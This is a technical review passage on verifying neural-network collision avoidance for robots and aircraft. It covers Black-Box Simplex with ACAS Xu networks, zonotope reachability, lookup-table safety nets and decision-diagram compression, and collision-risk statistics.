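The robots are points on a plane, and a command sets their acceleration. From step $k$ to step $k+1$, robot $i$ moves according to

$$p_i(k+1)=p_i(k)+\Delta t\,v_i(k),\qquad v_i(k+1)=v_i(k)+\Delta t\,a_i(k)$$

where $p_i$, $v_i$ and $a_i$ are its position, velocity and acceleration. A step $\Delta t$ lasts 0.3 seconds. The top speed is 2 and the greatest acceleration 1.5, in unspecified units of length. The circle has a radius of 10, and two robots must stay at least 1.7 apart.

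Both controllers use model-predictive control and plan ten steps ahead for all robots together. The advanced controller looks for accelerations that keep this cost low:

$$J_{ac}=\omega_s\sum_{i>j}\frac{1}{\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert^2}+\omega_t\sum_i\lVert p_i-r_i\rVert^2$$

The first sum grows as robots get close to each other, and the second grows with each robot's distance from its target $r_i$. The constants $\omega_s$ and $\omega_t$ set the relative importance of the two sums. The baseline controller keeps the first sum but replaces the second with a penalty on any robot that isn't heading straight out from the centre of the circle.

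Both cost functions penalise collisions but do not rule them out, and the numerical optimiser may miss the best solution. Sheikhi and colleagues deliberately made the controllers worse by limiting the optimiser's iterations.

A proposed plan consists of one command from the advanced controller, ten from the baseline controller and a final command of zero acceleration, after which the robots coast. The decision module accepts the plan if every pair of robots stays at least 1.7 apart at each step and if, at the end, rays drawn from the robots in their directions of travel do not cross. The robots start at rest, so the initial safe plan is to stay still.

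At step 11 of a run with seven robots, the baseline controller proposed a plan in which two robots' paths crossed. The module rejected it, and the stored plan moved the robots safely apart. The researchers deliberately did not return control to the advanced controller, so this run shows a recovery but not a completed crossing. In a harder run with 12 robots, the module rejected ten plans and handed control back each time a later plan passed. All 12 robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724.

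That minimum is close to the limit, and the check covers only whole steps. Two robots passing each other at top speed move 1.2 relative to each other in one step. A pair that is 1.7 apart at two successive checks could therefore come within 1.59 of each other in between (a calculation from the published parameters, not a result of the study).

### Checking a set of positions

If sensors are inexact or something pushes the robots off course, the module has to check every state the robots might be in. Sheikhi and colleagues did this with zonotopes, which are sets of the form

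$$Z=\Big\{\,c+\sum_{j}\beta_j g_j \;:\; -1\le\beta_j\le 1\Big\}$$

Here $c$ is the centre of the set, and each generator $g_j$ is a direction in which the true state may differ from $c$. The robots' equations of motion are linear, so the module can move the entire set forward in time by applying the same matrix to the centre and to every generator. This covers every possible starting point and takes much less computation than simulating many of them separately.

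The researchers tried two kinds of uncertainty on one moment of the seven-robot run, which has 28 state variables.

- **Sensor error.** Each robot's position and velocity could be wrong by up to 0.1. The set needed 112 generators, a number that stayed constant over time, and the computation took about 1.5 milliseconds.
- **Disturbances.** Each component of position and velocity could change by up to 0.02 at every step. This added 28 generators per step, for a total of 364 after 12 steps, and the computation took about 2 milliseconds.

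Both times are tiny compared with the 300 milliseconds between decisions. The extra space the robots need is more significant. With errors of 0.1 in both position and velocity, a robot could be 0.46 away from its predicted position after 12 steps. The predicted paths of two robots would then have to end about 2.6 apart to guarantee a separation of 1.7, which would make the 12-robot crossing much harder.

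Disturbances raise a more basic problem. Under this disturbance model, a plan that ends in coasting can never be permanently safe, because it would have to work forever. Suppose two robots coast directly away from each other at top speed. If every disturbance pushes them back towards each other, they stop separating within 100 steps, or 30 seconds, and then approach. This worst case is very unlikely, but the definition of permanent safety covers every possible disturbance. The robots would need an ending that corrects for drift, such as a controller that holds them in place.

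### What 20 runs show that one does not

Sheikhi and colleagues also tested command blending in repeated runs with larger groups of robots. When the module rejects a proposal, command blending returns only some of the robots to the stored plan. Each run lasted 200 steps, and a robot succeeded if it ended at or very near its target.

| Robots | Success, all switch together | Success, blending | Mean final distance from target, all switch together | Mean final distance, blending |
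|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 41.7% | 100% | 19.8 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 8.3% | 99.2% | 22.9 | 0.1 |
| 13 | 0% | 93.9% | 31.8 | 1.8 |
| 14 | 0% | 87.5% | 29.0 | 2.6 |
| 15 | 0% | 80.0% | 25.2 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 0% | 59.1% | 24.3 | 10.0 |

Without blending, no robot in groups of 13 or more reached its target. If the circle had the same radius of 10, every robot started 20 from its target, so these robots ended up further away than they began. The researchers describe a loop that the safety theorem allows: the stored plan drives all the robots out of the circle, the advanced controller regains control for a few steps, and then the module switches back to the stored plan.

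All 12 robots reached their targets in the earlier single run, but in the repeated test with 12 robots, the success rate without blending was 8.3 percent. Unless other settings changed, the single run was lucky.

Sheikhi and colleagues report 20 runs for each entry, but the means and standard deviations for the tests without blending match 12 runs, with 5 complete successes for 11 robots and 1 for 12 robots. This may be a reporting error. The figures also suggest that in each of these runs either every robot arrived or none did, as one would expect when a conflict between two robots sends the entire group back.

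### Rays that never cross

The rule about rays fails in more cases than the earlier example of two robots on parallel tracks. A robot can also pass too closely behind another one. Suppose that at the end of a plan

- robot A is at (0, 0) and moves right at a speed of 0.1
- robot B is at (−0.5, −5) and moves up at a speed of 2.

Robot A's ray covers only points with a horizontal coordinate of zero or more, and Robot B's ray stays at a horizontal coordinate of −0.5, so the rays never cross. The robots are about 5.0 apart, and the module accepts the plan.

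Robot B's position relative to A is $p=(-0.5,-5)$, and its relative velocity is $v=(-0.1,2)$. They are closest at

$$t^*=-\frac{p\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}=\frac{9.95}{4.01}\approx 2.5\text{ seconds}$$

and the distance between them is then

$$\sqrt{\lVert p\rVert^2-\frac{(p\cdot v)^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}}\approx 0.75$$

which is less than half the required 1.7. This counterexample is a calculation, not an event from the study, but both speeds are within the robots' limits. The baseline controller's habit of driving robots outwards doesn't rule such cases out either, since a fast robot can overtake a slow one on a neighbouring line.

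The rule also rejects safe plans, because two robots' rays intersect even when the robots cross the same point several seconds apart and never come close. The closest-approach calculation suggested earlier would remove this error too. Without it, the theorem's guarantee does not strictly apply to the robots. Accepting an unsafe plan would cause a violation only if the robots flew its coasting part, which requires the module to reject every later proposal for 12 steps.

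### F-16s with ACAS Xu as the backup

The aircraft study uses a much more detailed model, which *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018) had proposed as a challenge for verification tools. Each F-16 has 16 state variables, which describe its position, velocity, orientation, rotation, engine lag and low-level controllers, so a group of 15 has 240. All aircraft start at 807 feet per second (about 550 miles per hour) and at an altitude of 1,000 feet. The low-level controllers hold that speed and altitude, so the aircraft can only avoid each other by turning.

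The advanced controller is an autopilot that flies each aircraft towards a waypoint beyond the opposite side of the circle. The baseline controller uses the ACAS Xu prototype networks. Every two seconds, each aircraft runs the networks against every other aircraft, which takes 210 evaluations in total for a group of 15. Each aircraft then follows the closest turn advisory, presumably the one for the nearest aircraft that triggers a turn.

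This rule is crude because turning away from the nearest aircraft can mean turning towards another, whereas ACAS X weighs its scores for all intruders together. Sheikhi and colleagues list other reasons to distrust the baseline controller. Most analysis of the networks covers only two aircraft, and the networks' designers assumed that a turn begins immediately, but an F-16 has to roll first. At 807 feet per second, a steady level turn of 3 degrees per second requires a bank of about 53 degrees, by the standard turn formula. The networks also have known flaws even in the setting they were designed for, and Mehmood and colleagues call them unsafe.

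To build a plan, the baseline controller starts with the autopilot's command, simulates the aircraft forward, runs the networks again on the predicted state, and repeats this until the plan seems permanently safe. The decision module then checks three things:

1. Every aircraft stays within the limits of the model, so that, for instance, none of them stalls.
2. Every pair of aircraft keeps the safety distance at all times.
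3. At the end, each aircraft has had a roll angle of less than 15 degrees, and the distance between every pair has been growing, for several seconds.

A calculation supports the initial plan, in which every aircraft circles clockwise forever. If the 15 aircraft on the 90,000-foot circle turn at 3 degrees per second, each flies a smaller circle with a radius of about 15,400 feet and stays at least about 32,000 feet from the centre of the large one. The aircraft stay evenly spaced, so neighbours are always at least 13,000 feet apart. This works because they start in matching positions. Aircraft that meet at arbitrary places and headings could collide while circling, so a real system would need to check the plan for each new group.

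### Results for 3 to 15 aircraft

Sheikhi and colleagues compared Black-Box Simplex with a system in which the networks' advisories directly override the autopilot. Most tests used a safety distance of 1,500 feet, while the horizontal limit for a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is 500 feet.

| Aircraft | Circle diameter (ft) | Closest approach, networks alone (ft) | Required distance in the module (ft) | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex (ft) |
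|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 | 175 | 1,500 | 1,602 |
| 4 | 70,000 | 5,342 | 1,500 | 1,600 |
| 7 | 70,000 | 277 | 1,500, 1,000 and 500 | above the requirement in each run |
| 15 | 90,000 | collision | 1,500 | 1,500.5 |

The networks were meant for two aircraft, and with three they cause an NMAC when used alone. They are still good enough to supply escape plans, because the module discards the bad ones.

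In the four-aircraft case, both systems are safe, but the networks alone keep the aircraft more than three times as far apart. Sheikhi and colleagues count the smaller separation as an advantage of Black-Box Simplex, since the aircraft stay closer to their direct routes. This is fair with respect to the mission, but the architecture achieves it by delaying the avoidance manoeuvre for as long as the simulated plan still works, which leaves less distance to absorb errors in the model.

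In the seven-aircraft runs, engineers only had to enter a new value in the module to change the required safety distance, and the closest approach shrank as the requirement did. To get the same change from the networks, they would have had to recompute the score tables and retrain the networks.

In the 15-aircraft run, the minimum separation was only half a foot above the required 1,500 feet. Two F-16s flying at each other cover half a foot in about 0.3 milliseconds, so the run left practically no room for error in meeting the requirement. The protection against an NMAC comes from the 1,000 feet between that requirement and the NMAC threshold. Anyone who uses this design should therefore set the module's distance well above the separation they need.

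In this run and in the seven-aircraft case, the aircraft passed the centre in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. Each aircraft probably bent its path to pass the centre on the same side as the others, rather than flying laps around it. Fifteen evenly spaced aircraft 1,500 feet apart form a ring with a radius of about 3,600 feet, and a turn of 3 degrees per second at this speed has a radius more than four times as large.

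A symmetric start favours this roundabout pattern. Every aircraft sees the same situation, only rotated, so identical controllers tend to turn them all the same way. Engineers have also designed roundabouts deliberately, but the shape alone is little evidence of safety. Symbolaris' *Case Study* presents a classical roundabout manoeuvre that resolves a conflict and a fixed version that fails, a fault that a formal verification tool found.

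### What a roll angle of 15 degrees leaves open

The third condition in the aircraft check is meant to cover all the time after the plan ends. This works for straight flight at constant velocity because the squared distance follows the upward-opening parabola described earlier, so once the distance starts to grow, it keeps growing.

An aircraft with a roll angle of nearly 15 degrees is turning. In level flight at speed $V$, a roll angle $\varphi$ gives a turn rate of $g\tan\varphi/V$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 807 feet per second and 15 degrees, this is about 0.6 degrees per second, or 37 degrees in a minute.

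Two aircraft could end a plan flying side by side, 2,000 feet apart, each heading 2 degrees away from the other but banked almost 15 degrees towards it. The distance between them has been growing for the previous five seconds, from just over 1,500 feet, so the plan passes. If both keep this bank, the distance falls below 1,500 feet after about 12 seconds, and they collide after about 19.

This example is a calculation, and the networks' advisories would not produce it directly in these tests, because at 807 feet per second even a steady weak turn of 1.5 degrees per second needs 33 degrees of bank, which exceeds the 15-degree limit. The remaining risk comes from gentle turns, such as those of an autopilot correcting its course. The limit is less useful for slower aircraft. The ACAS Xu networks cover speeds down to 100 feet per second, and below about 330 feet per second a weak turn needs less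 than 15 degrees of bank, so an aircraft could pass the check while turning indefinitely.

Sheikhi and colleagues state the assumption that the aircraft continue straight and level. The check could enforce this by requiring a wings-level command at the end of every plan and simulating until the wings are level. The check should also require the distance to grow at some minimum rate, because an aircraft still turns slightly while it rolls out.

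### Can the check finish in two seconds?

On a laptop, the simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. Sheikhi and colleagues do not give the time for a complete check, but at this speed, simulating one minute of flight would take about 1.1 seconds per aircraft. Looking one minute ahead is reasonable, since an aircraft on the 90,000-foot circle takes 56 seconds to reach the centre.

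| Work for 15 aircraft, one minute ahead | Time (s) | Within two seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Check, one aircraft after another | 15 × 60 / 55 ≈ 16.4 | no |
| Check on six processor cores | 3 × 60 / 55 ≈ 3.3 | no |
| Check on 15 cores | 60 / 55 ≈ 1.1 | yes |
| Building the plan and then checking it, on 15 cores | 2 × 60 / 55 ≈ 2.2 | no |

The last row matters because the baseline controller must simulate the same minute to build the plan, and the module cannot reuse that simulation, since it comes from untrusted software. These figures exclude the work of coordinating the processors. They also exclude running the networks and calculating distances, which take little computation by comparison.

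When run serially, the module could look only about seven seconds ahead within its deadline. An unfinished check counts as a rejection, so in flight the 15 aircraft would circle safely and never reach their waypoints. In a simulation, the aircraft can wait until the check finishes.

The gap doesn't seem hard to close. On a single processor, the code would need to run about eight times faster for the check alone and about 16 times faster for the plan and the check together. The existing model is in Python, and compiled code is often that much faster. Ecosyste.ms' *f16_flight_dynamics* describes an efficient C++ version that can replace the Python model directly. Faster code would not make the model more accurate, though, and the developers of the C++ version make no claim about its accuracy.

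Allowing for uncertainty would be much harder for the aircraft than for the robots because the F-16's equations are nonlinear, so the robots' zonotope method cannot be applied directly. Sheikhi and colleagues doubt that Flow*, an established reachability tool for nonlinear systems, could handle 240 variables. The aircraft check therefore simulates one predicted path for each aircraft, without gusts or sensor errors.

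### How far a few symmetric scenarios go

The F-16 results come from six runs of Black-Box Simplex in four starting arrangements. They show that the method can work on a large nonlinear model with a faulty backup, and that the backup's plans were good enough to get 15 aircraft across the circle. One successful run is enough to show this, but six runs are too few to estimate reliably how often the method succeeds. Even if they were a random sample of traffic, six successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

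The test scenarios are also not a random sample. All the aircraft have the same speed and altitude, run the same software and follow one decision module. The task is artificially hard in some respects, because traffic rarely converges on a single point, but easier in others, because no aircraft overtakes another and the initial circling plan is safe by symmetry. In a perfect circle, each aircraft also has two equally close neighbours, so rounding errors or the order of the aircraft in the program may decide which advisory the closest-advisory rule selects.

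The 15-aircraft scenario is also less crowded than it looks. A ring of 15 aircraft spaced 1,500 feet apart has a radius 8 percent of the starting circle's. For 11 robots at their minimum distance, the figure is 30 percent, assuming they started from the same circle as in the earlier runs. Those robots reached their targets in fewer than half of the runs without blending. The comparison is rough because aircraft can't stop as robots can, but a smaller starting circle might well produce the same endless switching among the F-16s.

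The tests would be more informative if they used random encounters with different speeds, headings and arrival times, and recorded how often the module rejects a plan and how much longer each flight takes. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) have since moved in this direction for the ACAS Xu networks. Their closed-loop benchmarks range from cases with little uncertainty to the full verification problem, and the researchers use random analysis to estimate how close each case is to the boundary of safety. Applying the same approach to groups of aircraft could reveal the traffic density at which Black-Box Simplex stays safe but stops making progress.

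## Storing corrections for the network's errors

With a safety net, engineers prepare the corrections before flight. Because the lookup table has a finite number of states, they can run the network on every one, find the states where its advisory differs from the table's, and store the table's advisory for those states. Looking up a correction in flight is quick. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center measured average safety-net decision times of 20 to 46 microseconds on a desktop processor, while a Black-Box decision module may need seconds to simulate a plan for 15 aircraft.

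Let $G$ be the set of states in the table, $T(s)$ the table's advisory in state $s$ and $N(s)$ the network's. The combined controller is

$$g(s)=\begin{cases}T(s) & \text{if } N(s)\neq T(s)\\ N(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

so $g(s)=T(s)$ for every state in $G$, however bad the network is. A network that was always wrong would leave the whole table in the store. Better training therefore saves memory but doesn't make the system any more correct. Engineers also train and test the network on the same complete table. They would normally avoid this because it rewards memorising, but here memorising is the aim.

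### The 2021 hybrid controller

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, applied the idea to ACAS Xu. They checked regions instead of single states, dividing the space of encounters into boxes whose edges lie at the table's grid values. A box $B$ passes if

$$N(B)\subseteq T(B)$$

where $N(B)$ contains every advisory the network can output anywhere in the box, and $T(B)$ contains the advisories the table gives at its corners. If all the corners have "strong left", the network must output strong left throughout the box. If some have "weak left", it may output either. In 87 percent of the boxes, the table allowed only one advisory.

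1. DeepPoly, a fast verification tool, computes an over-approximation of the network's outputs in each box. The box passes if even this larger set is allowed. This step took about 15 minutes for each network design.
2. Two slower solvers, Reluplex and Planet, work on the boxes that DeepPoly left undecided. They took between 48 and 63 hours.
3. Any box that still has no proof goes into the safety net, together with the table's entries for it.

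In flight, a check module tests whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table's entries; otherwise, it runs the network.

The analysis covered 304,000 boxes, all with the aircraft at equal altitude, the ownship flying at 438 feet per second and the intruder at 414. Damour and colleagues consider these speeds usually the worst case. This is doubtful, because nearly all the NMACs that Bak and Tran found by simulation involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. The ACAS Xu tables have 12 values for each aircraft's speed, which form 11 intervals for each aircraft and 121 combinations. Covering them all would require nearly 37 million boxes. If solving time grew in proportion, the solvers would need eight months instead of 48 hours.

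The two selected designs agreed with the table on 95.4 and 95.8 percent of states. According to Christensen and colleagues, the first needed 122 MB for the networks and 162 kB for the safety net, and the second needed 218 MB and 39 kB. The second design's larger networks therefore reduced the safety net by 123 kB but took up 96 MB more. It is unclear why the network figures are so large. The first design has 50 neurons per layer, like the public ACAS Xu networks, and all 45 of those fit in under 3 MB.

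### Which networks leave the fewest errors

Damour and colleagues tried only a few designs and didn't release their code. Christensen and colleagues ran a wider comparison on HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS and published the results in reproducible form. They varied four things:

- the rule each neuron applies to its sum: ReLU, LeakyReLU (which lets a small fraction of a negative sum through) or GELU (a smooth curve)
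- the number of hidden layers, from 2 to 7
- the number of neurons per layer, from 25 to 200
- the training target, either all the scores or a "one-hot" code with 1 for the best advisory and 0 for the others.

This makes 120 combinations, and they trained each one five times for every network in the two systems. ReLU and the one-hot code did best, in networks with three to five layers of about 50 to 100 neurons. In the smaller networks, the one-hot code cut the number of stored corrections at least tenfold. The typical HorizontalCAS network made more errors than the typical VerticalCAS one. Christensen and colleagues suspect the cause is the jump in the angles from 180 to −180 degrees, which also seems to have caused one of Bak and Tran's NMACs. They suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle instead.

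For the final systems, they kept the best of the five training runs for each network.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| States in the table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| States the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

VerticalCAS has the lower average here even though its typical network made fewer errors. A few bad networks could explain this. VerticalCAS has only nine networks, so one that failed on 20 percent of its states would be enough.

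### Network size against table size

Suppose a network has $P$ parameters of four bytes each and gets a fraction $a$ of its $n$ states right. If each correction takes $b$ bytes, the total memory is

$$M = 4P + b\,n\,(1-a)$$

A larger network increases the first term and usually reduces the second. Each HorizontalCAS network covers 53,792 states. Christensen and colleagues used a search tree that takes about 210 bytes per correction, and they calculate that a compact format would need 13 bytes. The table below compares three networks with three hidden layers. The middle row uses the study's average accuracy, and the other two rows use accuracies assumed for illustration.

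| Neurons per layer | Network (kB) | States right | Corrections | Total at 210 bytes each (kB) | Total at 13 bytes each (kB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 | 99% | 538 | 135 | 29 |
| 100 | 84 | 99.65% | 188 | 124 | 87 |
| 200 | 329 | 99.8% | 108 | 351 | 330 |

The middle-sized network is best when the corrections are stored in a search tree, but the smallest is clearly best when they are stored in the compact format. Even a network of 100 neurons per layer that needed no corrections would take more memory than the smallest network and all its corrections. The study's preferred size therefore depends partly on an inefficient way of storing the corrections.

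Compared with the simplified systems' own tables, storage falls about eightfold for HorizontalCAS, from 40.6 MB, and about fivefold for VerticalCAS, from 1.22 GB. Christensen and colleagues report larger savings, almost three orders of magnitude for HorizontalCAS and slightly more than one for VerticalCAS, because they compare both systems with the 4 GiB needed for a full ACAS X table.

Even those factors overstate the savings, because the tables contain a score for every advisory and the one-hot networks don't reproduce the scores. An array that stores only the best advisory for each state, at one byte per state, would take 2.1 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 34.8 MiB for VerticalCAS. Each is smaller than the corresponding safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that compact storage would reduce the VerticalCAS system to about 20 MiB, but an array with half a byte per state, which is enough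 to distinguish nine advisories, would take 17.4 MiB. The network does not seem to save memory at this scale.

Compression matters more for the full-scale system, but its safety net may be too large. Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion states per network for ACAS Xu. At an error rate of 0.35 percent, each network would need 4.2 million corrections, or about 88 MB at 21 bytes each (five coordinates and an advisory). Forty networks would need 3.5 GB, far more than the 512 MB in the flight management computer mentioned earlier. Christensen and colleagues warn that their figures are not size estimates for a certified system.

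### What happens between grid points

A network that is right at two neighbouring grid points can still be wrong between them. Christensen and colleagues checked the network only at grid points, so their system rounds each measured state to the nearest grid point before looking up a stored correction or running the network. Such a check works for networks of any size or type, as Bak and Tran note of their own rounding method.

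Rounding can remove information that matters. Neighbouring angles in the HorizontalCAS grid are 9 degrees apart, so the system treats an intruder 11,000 feet away and 4 degrees to the left or right of the ownship's nose as directly ahead. These two positions are about 770 feet to either side of the ownship's course. If the intruder is flying the opposite way, a right turn increases the separation when the intruder is on the left, and a left turn does when it is on the right, but the system issues the same advisory for both.

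The box method needs no rounding because its guarantee covers every point in the box, but it is less strict about which advisory is correct. If the advisories at a box's corners include both strong left and strong right, the network may output either one anywhere in the box, and could switch between them from one second to the next.

Researchers also disagree about whether rounding changes the original system. Christensen and colleagues call it a deliberate deviation because they believe the table-based system interpolates scores between grid points. They cite the 2018 compression study, but in that study Julian and colleagues describe using the nearest point. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) also describe ACAS Xu as using the nearest point in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. If the original system does use the nearest point, rounding gives the same advisory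 as the table for any single measured state.

### Agreement with an unproven table

Christensen and colleagues count an output as correct if it matches the table, so their 100 percent correct outputs include the table's mistakes. Nobody has proved the table safe, and Jeannin and colleagues found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe.

Boniol and colleagues tested the ten properties from the Reluplex study on the ACAS Xu tables, and four failed for at least one previous advisory. Two of the four concern scores, which the compressed tables do not contain, so the tested versions must differ from the originals. The other two require the system to command a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left, and never to command a strong turn when vertical separation is large. Both hold when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", the only case the Reluplex study examined,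 but they fail after at least one other advisory, so the tables evidently do not behave everywhere as engineers might expect.

The main reason to use the table as the standard is certification. Damour and colleagues treat the table as part of the official requirements, so a controller that always matches it meets them, and the safety argument for the table carries over to the controller. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) develops this into a structured argument for regulators. Damour and colleagues don't consider agreement with the table sufficient, and also plan simulations and reachability analysis of the whole system.

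The two kinds of proof would work well together. Julian and Kochenderfer's closed-loop proof for HorizontalCAS covers their own networks, and the analysis would have to be repeated for a corrected network with rounded inputs because it can give different advisories. Rounding would make part of that analysis easier, since the advisory is constant throughout the region around each grid point. A lookup could then replace the verification tool used to work out what the network might do there.

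### Compressing the table without a network

Boniol and colleagues store the advisories in a binary decision diagram instead of using a network. This is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in which identical parts appear only once. The order of the questions affects its size. For example, if the flowchart for "(x and y) or (y and z)" starts with y, the condition is false when y is false, and otherwise depends only on whether x or z is true. Starting with x would require more boxes.

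For ACAS Xu, each question concerns one bit of the encounter state. Thirty bits are enough to specify the time to loss of vertical separation, the distance, the two angles and the two speeds. Boniol and colleagues number the grid values so that neighbouring values differ in only one bit. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so this numbering allows them to be merged in the diagram. For the previous advisory "strong right", a better order of questions reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

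The compressed diagrams give the same advisory as the original tables at every grid point. Boniol and colleagues checked this by generating a C program from the diagrams and comparing its output with every table entry. Between grid points, the advisory depends on rounding, as it does with the tables.

There are five tables, one for each previous advisory, with nearly 90 million states each. Each table takes 944 MB, while its diagram takes between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, and all five diagrams together take about 12 MB. Much of this reduction comes from dropping the scores. Boniol and colleagues estimate that a table with only the best advisory would take about 94 MB, still more than 30 times the size of the largest diagram.

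They give the combined size of a network and its safety net as 65 MB or more per table. This figure comes from a doctoral thesis that fixed one of the table's parameters. Christensen and colleagues report a much smaller size, 4.76 MiB, but it covers only about 2 million states, while the five diagrams cover some 450 million.

A network for these tables might need many corrections. Boniol and colleagues tested five of the public networks, which matched the tables in 92 to 99 percent of the states where no turn is necessary but in only 57 to 70 percent of those where one is. Julian and colleagues had reported 90 to 94 percent for turn advisories. The 2018 table had 120 million states, so the two groups used different tables, which probably explains part of the gap. Networks trained on the tables that Boniol and colleagues used would presumably match them more often.

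The diagrams are also fast.

| Hardware | Diagram, average (µs) | Diagram, slowest (µs) | Network, average (µs) | Network, slowest (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 0.45 | 2,640 | 1.6 | 3,010 |
| BeagleBone Green (small embedded board) | 7.4 | 5,786 | 514 | 16,358 |
| Kria KR260 (embedded board) | 3.1 | 188 | 199 | 1,400 |

On a programmable chip, every decision took between 1.2 and 2.2 microseconds, although the diagram used over 70 percent of the chip's internal memory. The network timings may be unreliable, because the fastest on the desktop was 9 nanoseconds, which seems too short for the roughly 13,000 multiplications that one of these networks requires. All the times in the table are far below the one second between advisories, so both methods are fast enough.

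If a system needs only the best advisory against one intruder, the diagrams seem the better choice. They cover far more states in little memory, and a program can check properties on them directly, without a neural-network verifier. A network's remaining advantage is that it can also provide scores.

### Why the guarantee covers one intruder at a time

ACAS Xu handles several intruders by combining the scores for each one, for example by adding them. Suppose the ownship is flying between two intruders and the tables give these costs, where lower is better:

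| Advisory | First intruder | Second intruder | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Clear of conflict | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Strong right | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The best choice is to fly straight between the two intruders. A decision diagram or a one-hot network returns only "strong left" for the first intruder and "strong right" for the second, which doesn't show that flying straight is nearly as good for both.

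A network's scores can be added across intruders, but the safety net does not check their values. Suppose the network gives clear of conflict a score of 8 instead of 3 for the first intruder. Strong left still has the lowest, and therefore best, score for that intruder. The network and the table select the same advisory, so engineers store no correction. But the sum for clear of conflict rises to 11, and the ownship turns towards one of the intruders.

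The same problem can occur with a single intruder whose position is uncertain, because ACAS Xu averages the scores over several estimates of the state. A system that stores only advisories can't compute that average, and a safety net does not guarantee the scores being averaged. To solve both problems, the compressed table would also have to reproduce the scores. Boniol and colleagues estimate that this would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams substantially larger. They suggest handling the large regions where no manoeuvre is needed separately, which might free enough space for the scores.

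## Collision-risk estimates and the evidence regulators ask for

A neural network with a safety net is only as safe as the lookup table it copies. Regulators accepted the table-based ACAS Xa largely based on simulations and flight tests. Such evidence can be used to estimate how often a near mid-air collision (NMAC) will happen, but not to rule one out.

The main argument for measuring risk is that a worst-case proof gives a very unlikely manoeuvre the same weight as a common one. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, use an aircraft model in which the ownship accelerates against its advisory 20 percent of the time, to account for pilot error. If each second is independent, the chance of ten wrong seconds in a row is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. A reachability analysis that allows the wrong acceleration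 at all has to allow it every second. Almost any system then fails the analysis, because a pilot who always does the opposite of the advisory can fly into the intruder. Julian and Kochenderfer avoided this only by assuming narrow limits on acceleration.

But pilots' errors are not independent from one second to the next. A pilot who misreads an advisory may go on misreading it, and the crew over Überlingen kept following the controller instead of the advisory. If one pilot in 1,000 flies the wrong way for a whole encounter, ten wrong seconds in a row are about 10,000 times more likely than in the calculation above. Errors in the model of pilots and traffic can therefore make a risk estimate badly wrong.

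### Encounter models and the risk ratio

An encounter model is a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they are close to each other. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues describe models that researchers built before ACAS X, using nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. The researchers picked out the encounters, extracted quantities such as altitude and speed, and fitted a probability distribution that preserves the relationships between them, such as that aircraft tend to fly faster at high altitude.

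Encounter models usually consist of two Bayesian networks, which are graphs of how quantities depend on each other. One network generates the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and the other generates the changes at each time step. When both aircraft are in contact with air traffic control, its instructions affect how they move relative to each other, so a "correlated" model generates the two paths jointly. For aircraft flying by sight, an "uncorrelated" model generates each path separately. New types of aircraft have little radar history, so their models rely partly on expert judgement.

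In a Monte Carlo simulation, engineers draw a large number of encounters from the model and fly each one with and without the collision avoidance system. The risk ratio compares the results:

$$\text{risk ratio}=\frac{P(\text{NMAC with the system})}{P(\text{NMAC without the system})}$$

A risk ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a ratio of 0 means it prevents every NMAC. The factors of 8 and 62 mentioned earlier for TCAS correspond to risk ratios of about 0.125 and 0.016.

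The risk ratio counts both the NMACs that the system fails to prevent and those it causes. Suppose 1,000 simulated encounters end in an NMAC without the system. With it, 100 of them still do, and so do 25 encounters that would otherwise have been harmless. The risk ratio is 125/1,000, or 0.125, but the system caused a fifth of the remaining NMACs. Bak and Tran's case of a network turning the ownship back into the intruder's path is a failure of the second kind.

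A system can also easily get a low ratio by alerting constantly, so evaluators count alerts in harmless encounters, reversals, and advisories that make the aircraft cross altitudes.

The risk ratio does not give the risk per flight hour, which also depends on how often encounters happen. Suppose an aircraft has one encounter of the modelled kind every 1,000 hours. At the 1.45 NMACs per 10,000 encounters that Julian and colleagues measured for their networks, it would have an NMAC about once in 7 million hours. In airspace with ten times as many encounters, the hourly risk could be ten times as high even with the same risk ratio.

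### Zero failures in N trials

Engineers often run a simulation and see no failures at all. If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of N clean trials is $(1-p)^N$. The upper 95 percent bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^N=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It is accurate for more than about 30 trials and too pessimistic for fewer.

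| Trials without a failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 6 (the F-16 runs of Black-Box Simplex) | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1.5 million (one batch of Bak and Tran's simulations) | 2 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

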